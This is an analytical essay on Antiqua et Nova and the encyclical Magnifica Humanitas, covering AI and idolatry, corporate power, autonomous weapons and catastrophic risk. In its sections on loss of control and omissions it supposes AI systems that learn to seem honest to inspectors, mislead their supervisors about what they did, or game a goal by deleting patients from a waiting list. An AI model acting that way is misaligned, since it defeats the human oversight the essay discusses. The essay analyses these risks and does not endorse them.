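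Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed discussions on Reddit, whose users may not be typical. Some users turned to AI for spiritual guidance because they had no teacher at hand, which suggests that they saw it as second best rather than as a god. Others rejected it as a moral authority. In *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), participants accepted AI images of a deity more readily than AI that made the deity seem to speak or give guidance. Speech therefore troubled people even in a tradition that uses images in worship, as par. 105 would suggest.

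### A reply from an AGI optimist

Someone who hopes for AGI can accept the ban on idolatry and deny having broken it. They may want AGI for its results, and nobody accuses a cancer researcher of idolatry for expecting a great deal from a drug. Some of the best support for this reply comes from the note itself, which calls scientific achievements gifts from God (par. 37) and technological progress "part of God's plan for creation" (par. 117). A believer who accepts those claims could thank God for AGI.

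The optimist can also point to a gap in par. 104, which links scientists who are hopeful about AGI to people who seek meaning in AI only with the phrase "at the same time". The dicasteries offer no evidence that these are the same people. Someone can be enthusiastic about technology and still respect papal teaching. McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reports Gates's support for *Magnifica Humanitas*.

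The reply works for most hopes about medicine or prosperity, but less well for the hope that AGI will govern on humanity's behalf, because *Antiqua et Nova* objects to sharing responsibilities with AI as well as to revering it (par. 105).

### How a few companies gain power

The argument about power applies even if no one worships a machine. *Antiqua et Nova* observes in par. 41 that some technologies reinforce relations of power that conflict with a proper understanding of the person. Note 86 quotes Francis, who called technology "an arrangement of power" because it enables some people to act and prevents others from acting.

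According to par. 53, a few powerful companies control the mainstream AI applications, and no individual can fully oversee the datasets behind them. That makes it hard to say who is answerable for what a system does, which leaves room to use it for private gain or to steer public opinion in an industry's favour. The dicasteries call the result "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive", which can manipulate consciences and the democratic process. The worry is older than today's chatbots. Francis used these words in 2019, quoting an assembly of bishops from the year before.

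Antiqua et Nova warns that wealth could also become concentrated. Large AI companies could keep the value that AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it (par. 64). Human labour could also lose its economic value (par. 68). Workers would then lose bargaining power as well as wages, although the note does not spell out that consequence.

The technocratic paradigm helps explain why a society might tolerate all this. People who think this way put efficiency before dignity, as if "reality, goodness, and truth automatically flow from technological and economic power" (par. 54). Because they judge by capability, they have no basis for criticising the company with the most capable system. Francis wanted AI to become a "bulwark" against the paradigm (par. 68), but *Antiqua et Nova* does not explain how it could.

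Par. 53 combines two problems, concentrated power and lack of oversight, that can occur separately. A hundred small companies could each train AI on data that nobody oversees, and competition would not make them accountable. An audit would not weaken a monopoly, which could already be keeping excellent records.

### The note's remedies

Antiqua et Nova mostly addresses accountability. It calls for defining who is responsible at each stage of a decision made with AI, with human decision-makers ultimately responsible (par. 44). If a bank uses AI to refuse a loan, for instance, someone at the bank must answer for the refusal. The note also calls in general terms for regulation (par. 46) and for action at every level of society under subsidiarity (par. 110), and it says regulators should watch for excessive surveillance (par. 93).

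These measures would make powerful companies more accountable but would not reduce their power. The dicasteries do not discuss who should own AI systems or the computers that run them, whether competition law should restrain the largest developers, or which institution should supervise them. They come closest in par. 65, where they encourage a diversity of economic and financial institutions. Some reticence is reasonable in a doctrinal note, since the dicasteries have no special competence in competition law, but the note offers no direct remedy for the concentration of power described in par. 53.

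### What Leo XIV adds

*Magnifica Humanitas* goes further on ownership. Catholic teaching holds that God intended the earth's goods for everyone, which limits what owners may do with their property. In par. 67 Leo XIV applies this principle, called the universal destination of goods, to data and algorithms. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse finds this one of the encyclical's most intellectually striking ideas. Applying the principle this way allows Catholics to question a company's exclusive claim to its data as well as how it shares its profits.

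Leo also applies subsidiarity to technology companies. Catholics have often used the principle to stop states from taking over the work of families and local associations. *Antiqua et Nova* lists corporations as one of several levels of society, before governments (par. 110), whereas Leo identifies technology companies as the highest level of power in the digital world (par. 71), so they must not impose their rules from above in "an opaque and unilateral manner". Risse makes the same diagnosis without the theology, calling it "technological power without governance".

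In par. 107 Leo raises the problem of aligning AI with values that only a few people have chosen. Better alignment techniques would not solve it, since a well-aligned system carries out its makers' choices more reliably. Anthropic's research is a small example. The company defined sycophancy, measured it with its own model and concentrated its retraining on relationship advice, where sycophantic answers were most numerous, although the rate was highest for spirituality. These choices were defensible, and the newer models improved across all the topics, but a company made them for people of every religion who ask its model about God.

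Leo's call to "disarm" AI (par. 110) is less definite. Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* interprets it as giving up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company had changed its attitude in this way.

A Catholic critic complains in The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves* that the encyclical sounds lofty but has no consequences. The critic points out that Leo did not restrict AI even in Catholic schools, where the Church could act without waiting for governments or companies.

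Defenders of free markets fear the opposite, that governments will act on the encyclical. *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, attributes concentration partly to economies of scale and the need to recover large research costs, and denies that "big is bad" is Catholic teaching. The denial is a fair reading of Leo's words on subsidiarity, which concern how companies use their position. But the efficiency of large companies does not answer the worry in par. 53 about their influence over public opinion.

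The InfoVaticana column *Markets, mercy, and true prudence* (2026) argues that heavy, vague or premature regulation can entrench the corporate power that Catholics fear, because large firms can afford compliance departments and lobbyists. This is a serious objection to the note's general call for regulation, which doesn't address costs to small firms. The objection is much weaker against competition law or rules that apply only to the largest developers.

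## What does the note say about catastrophic risk, and what does it leave out?

*Antiqua et Nova* warns about the companies that control AI, and also warns that people could lose control of it or use it to kill on a large scale. The note discusses these dangers mainly in par. 45, in the part on ethics, and in pars. 99–103, in the section on warfare. The term "existential risk" appears only in par. 101.

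### Losing control of systems that learn

The dicasteries begin par. 45 by reassuring readers that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", even though the systems may learn without supervision and follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct. They then concede that people's ability to keep control "may effectively diminish" as the systems learn more independently. They end the paragraph by asking how to ensure that AI works for people and not against them, but don't answer the question there.

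The meaning of "assigned" matters because developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour through training, rather than writing a goal into it line by line. They reward some kinds of behaviour, and the training process adjusts the model until it behaves that way more often.

Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system deletes patients from the list without treating them. The system has pursued the goal it was given, but the hospital stated that goal badly. Par. 45 can accommodate this case.

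If developers want a system to report honestly and reward it whenever inspectors believe its reports, the system might learn to aim at being believed, which matches honesty only as long as the inspectors can check the reports. Nobody assigned that goal, so this is a purer form of misalignment, and par. 45, taken literally, excludes it.

The word "ultimately" lets the claim be read more loosely, to mean that every goal an AI system has can be traced back to human choices, including choices with results that nobody wanted. This looser reading is true but not reassuring, and it fits the dicasteries' worry about control better than the literal one does. Leo XIV's later remark that developers "cultivate" AI more than they build it also counts against the literal reading, since a grower does not choose every trait of a plant.

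Paragraph 45 therefore does not examine misalignment or rule it out. But its wording could lead readers to assume that people assign all of an AI system's goals, and so to look for someone who gave a bad order even when nobody did.

Antiqua et Nova is clearer about people giving up control voluntarily. It says in par. 104 that humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. In n. 91 it quotes Francis's warning to the G7 that people would face "a future without hope" if they had to depend on the choices of machines. This could happen even if every system worked as intended, because people might hand over one decision after another for convenience.

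### From autonomous weapons to existential risk

The warfare section begins with harms that don't require advanced AI. Francis had observed that operating weapons by remote control makes soldiers less aware of the devastation they cause and their responsibility for it. The dicasteries add in par. 99 that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which undermines the principle that war must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. They also fear a destabilising arms race.

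Paragraph 100 concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. The dicasteries repeat Francis's call to reconsider developing these weapons and to prohibit their use, and his rule that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Footnote 186 cites the Holy See's April 2024 statement to the UN Disarmament Commission that such weapons can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with the laws of war.

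This objection does not depend on how accurate the weapons are. For the dicasteries, a machine that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do would still lack moral judgement, so its better record would not justify letting it decide who dies.

People outside the Church make the same argument. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects that the person who authorises an autonomous weapon never has to face the killing. It also quotes the UN Secretary-General, who called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed".

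Antiqua et Nova calls it "a small step" from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction (par. 101). It says this is why some AI researchers see an existential risk in technology that could act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself. The note says this danger "demands serious attention".

The step from autonomous weapons to existential risk is larger than *Antiqua et Nova* suggests. A drone that recognises faces and carries explosives can kill without any general intelligence, and an army could buy a million of them. But the researchers who worry most about extinction usually fear a highly capable system that pursues goals its makers never intended. Such a system might do great harm through computer networks or by persuading people to act for it, even if nobody had built it as a weapon, so a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent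 that harm.

Because the note discusses existential risk as part of its treatment of weapons, the remedy it offers also concerns war. The dicasteries repeat a call from *Gaudium et Spes*, a 1965 document of the Second Vatican Council, to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude". The council was writing in the nuclear age about weapons that people choose to fire. A new attitude to war would do little about a catastrophe that began in a company's research laboratory in peacetime.

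In par. 103, which is broader, the dicasteries ask people to oppose every use of technology that inherently threatens life or dignity, and they call for the strictest ethical scrutiny of AI in armaments. It is unclear whether the first request covers AGI. AGI would have many applications, most of them harmless, so a critic relying on this paragraph would have to show that building AGI at all is a threat to life.

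### Is misuse the more pressing danger?

In par. 102, *Antiqua et Nova* grants that the "theoretical risks of AI" deserve attention, but calls it "more immediate and pressing" that malicious individuals might misuse the technology. In n. 189 it quotes Francis's fear that sophisticated weapons could help terrorists or people trying to destabilise legitimate governments.

There is a good case for this order. Human beings have committed many atrocities (par. 102), and malicious people can already use AI. Societies also have some experience of restraining dangerous people through laws, police and treaties, but none of restraining a machine that has escaped control. Parents, teachers and pastors, the note's main readers, can do more about fraud and deepfakes than about the training of advanced models.

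Events in war also support paying attention to present harms. Shortly before Leo's encyclical appeared, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, reported in Compact that the US government had confirmed that a fully autonomous weapon had killed a civilian, the first such confirmation by any state. This death fits par. 100 better than par. 102 because it happened after a military delegated the decision and did not require a malicious individual.

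The case against the ranking starts from the idea that a danger can be "pressing" without being "immediate". For example, a danger ten years away is pressing now if it takes ten years to prevent.

The dicasteries expect people to respond to AI as its effects become clearer (par. 110). That is sensible for most misuse, since a society can change its laws after a wave of fraud, but nobody would be left to respond to extinction. Even a small probability of extinction would be serious. A hypothetical 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Catholic moral reasoning involves more than such sums, but prudence also requires people to weigh how grave and how reversible a harm would be.

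The word "theoretical" is also outdated. The AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP show how quickly an ability can stop being hypothetical, though they don't show that a system would resist control. One of the proofs came from a model that Anthropic was using internally, so companies may be running the most capable systems before any outside criminal can use them. A failure of control could then happen before the misuse that par. 102 puts first.

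The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the note's introduction. Par. 102 treats AI as an extension of human power, "like any tool", but par. 3 distinguishes AI from other inventions, partly because it makes some choices autonomously. The more closely a system fits that description, the less one can infer about its dangers from the history of human wrongdoing.

On balance, the note's ranking of dangers reasonably described what people faced in January 2025, but it is a poor guide to where they should put their effort now. The ranking can be revised because it is a prudential judgement.

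### Six omissions

The note omits six subjects that are prominent in discussions of catastrophic AI risk. The table lists each with the closest passage in the note.

| Missing subject | Closest passage in the note | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Control over self-learning systems may diminish | 45 |
| Deception by AI systems themselves | AI produces falsehoods by accident, and people use it to deceive | 86–87 |
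| Engineered pandemics | AI can provide early warning of public health emergencies | 95 |
| A race between AI companies | A few companies hold power over AI, and autonomous weapons may start an arms race | 53, 99 |
| Any probability or date for a catastrophe | AGI is hypothetical, and AI's future capabilities are unpredictable | 9, 102, 104 |
| Any call to pause or limit AGI | Nations should prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons | 100 |

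Some of these gaps matter less than others. The lack of probabilities is easy to excuse because a doctrinal note is not a forecast. Pandemics would have been a powerful example, but the misuse described in par. 102 already clearly covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

The omission of deception by AI systems is more serious, because it affects the note's main safeguard. In par. 44 the dicasteries want human decision-makers to bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. A person can exercise that responsibility only with accurate information. If a system misled its supervisors about what it had done, a human would still approve the decision but would not really control it.

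The note similarly omits the race between companies. A developer may want to test a model for longer but release it early for fear that a rival will do so first. The note's repeated appeals to individual conscience do not solve this problem, because one company's restraint may just benefit another. Solving it requires a rule that binds all the competitors at once.

The first International AI Safety Report was published a day after the note. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the large group of experts who wrote it for governments. The report discusses biological attacks under malicious use and treats loss of control separately, as a kind of malfunction, so it has a category for catastrophes that no one intends, which the note lacks. The experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, a view close to par. 102, but they disagreed widely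 about the following years.

### Later Church voices on AGI

The International Theological Commission, which advises the doctrinal dicastery, returned to AGI in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?"), a document on transhumanism and posthumanism. In a passage that Jones quotes in Compact, the commission says AGI could have "profound consequences that risk escaping human control" if people consciously weaken or abandon specific aspects of human intelligence.

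The commission warns that the consequences of AGI might escape control because people have let their own abilities decay, rather than because a machine has gone rogue. This danger is closer to the voluntary surrender in par. 104 than to the diminishing control in par. 45. The commission also declines to say whether AGI is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation", which is slightly more open than the note's description of it as "hypothetical".

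Jones calls the commission's discussion of AGI the first substantial mention of it in magisterial teaching. That is hard to accept, because the dicasteries had already defined AGI in par. 9 of the note and recorded the fear that it could "eclipse the human person". They also stated what kind of thing it would be in par. 10 and discussed the hopes people place in it in par. 104. Jones might mean that the note does not substantially discuss AGI's consequences, which would be fairer. But the note still has the better claim on authority, because it counts as magisterial teaching and the commission's documents normally do not.

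Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan professor of moral philosophy who advises the Vatican on AI, goes much further in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. He calls it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems or to delegate too many critical decisions to them. He thinks superintelligence should be developed only with clear public consent and a broad, verified scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. He also wants binding international treaties and red lines, with independent bodies to enforce them.

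Benanti describes circumstances in which work on superintelligence could go ahead, although Jones reports his view as a flat refusal. The difference is small in practice for now, because a developer who accepted Benanti's conditions would have to stop until scientists agreed. Benanti's essay supplies the limit on advanced AI that the note lacks, but it is an adviser's opinion and does not bind Catholics.

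Jones offers human cloning as a precedent for such a limit. The Church was one of many institutions that rejected cloning early, and he credits the resulting taboo with restraining governments, entrepreneurs and scientists for twenty years. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because AI developers profit from each step towards more capable systems, whereas few companies expected to make a fortune from cloning people. There is also no obvious line between a useful model and a dangerous one.

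### What *Magnifica Humanitas* keeps and drops

Leo XIV says more about weapons in his encyclical than the dicasteries did. He insists that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports. *RTMH*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, highlights Leo's practical demands that a particular person be responsible for every potentially lethal decision, that investigators be able to reconstruct how a system reached it, and that nations agree to curb the technological arms race.

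Leo also forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The word "irreversible" makes this rule broader than Francis's. Although Leo is writing about war, a theologian could extend his reasoning to an AI system that controlled a power grid or designed its own successor.

But Leo does not mention AGI or the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) treats this as a retreat and says the Vatican had "done better before", in *Antiqua et Nova*. The article praises the passages on weapons and surveillance but compares much of the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022. It also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wanted guidance for a time when "we are eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet".

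Transformer is right that the note covers AGI and catastrophic risk, but Jones describes it more accurately in Compact, saying the Vatican had put "little emphasis" on catastrophic risks. The dicasteries gave existential risk one paragraph and, in the next, ranked it below misuse. In par. 9 they also mentioned the fear that AI could eclipse humans, using almost the same word as Ball, but they didn't say what people should do about it.

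Häggström considers the omission a worse flaw than Leo's treatment of work and automation, which he finds superficial. He fears that readers will take the silence to mean that extinction is too remote or speculative to take seriously. Like Mowshowitz, he traces the omission to par. 99 of the encyclical, where Leo denies that AI understands anything. Mowshowitz argues that if AI is always a mere tool, questions about existential risk never come up. He also thinks Leo's proposed agreement on the arms race has the wrong target and should restrain the most advanced AI instead.

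*Antiqua et Nova* is a counterexample to the simple version of this explanation. The dicasteries also denied that AI can think, but they still wrote about existential risk. The denial may have influenced their approach, though. They discussed the risk in terms of weapons, which everyone considers tools, and did not mention a system with aims of its own.

Leo's defenders can point to par. 98, where he warns that statements about AI quickly become outdated, as a reason for him to focus on dangers that do not depend on technical forecasts. A Roman Catholic commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but thinks critics expected the wrong kind of document, because the encyclical is about Catholic social teaching in an age of AI and not about AI itself.

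Defenders can also point to passages in the encyclical that a later teaching on catastrophic risk could build on. Leo acknowledges that developers understand their systems poorly, and he wants political institutions "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating" (par. 107). In *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, the chair of the Elders, a group of former world leaders, applauds the call to "disarm" AI and says that only a similar spirit offers hope of tackling "all the existential threats facing humanity".

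These passages show that Leo's approach is compatible with concern about extinction, but they do not express that concern. He also defends slower adoption of AI, but that would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Leo could have raised the risk of extinction while remaining cautious about forecasts. The dicasteries called AGI hypothetical and gave no date for it, yet still said that the risk to humanity's survival "demands serious attention".
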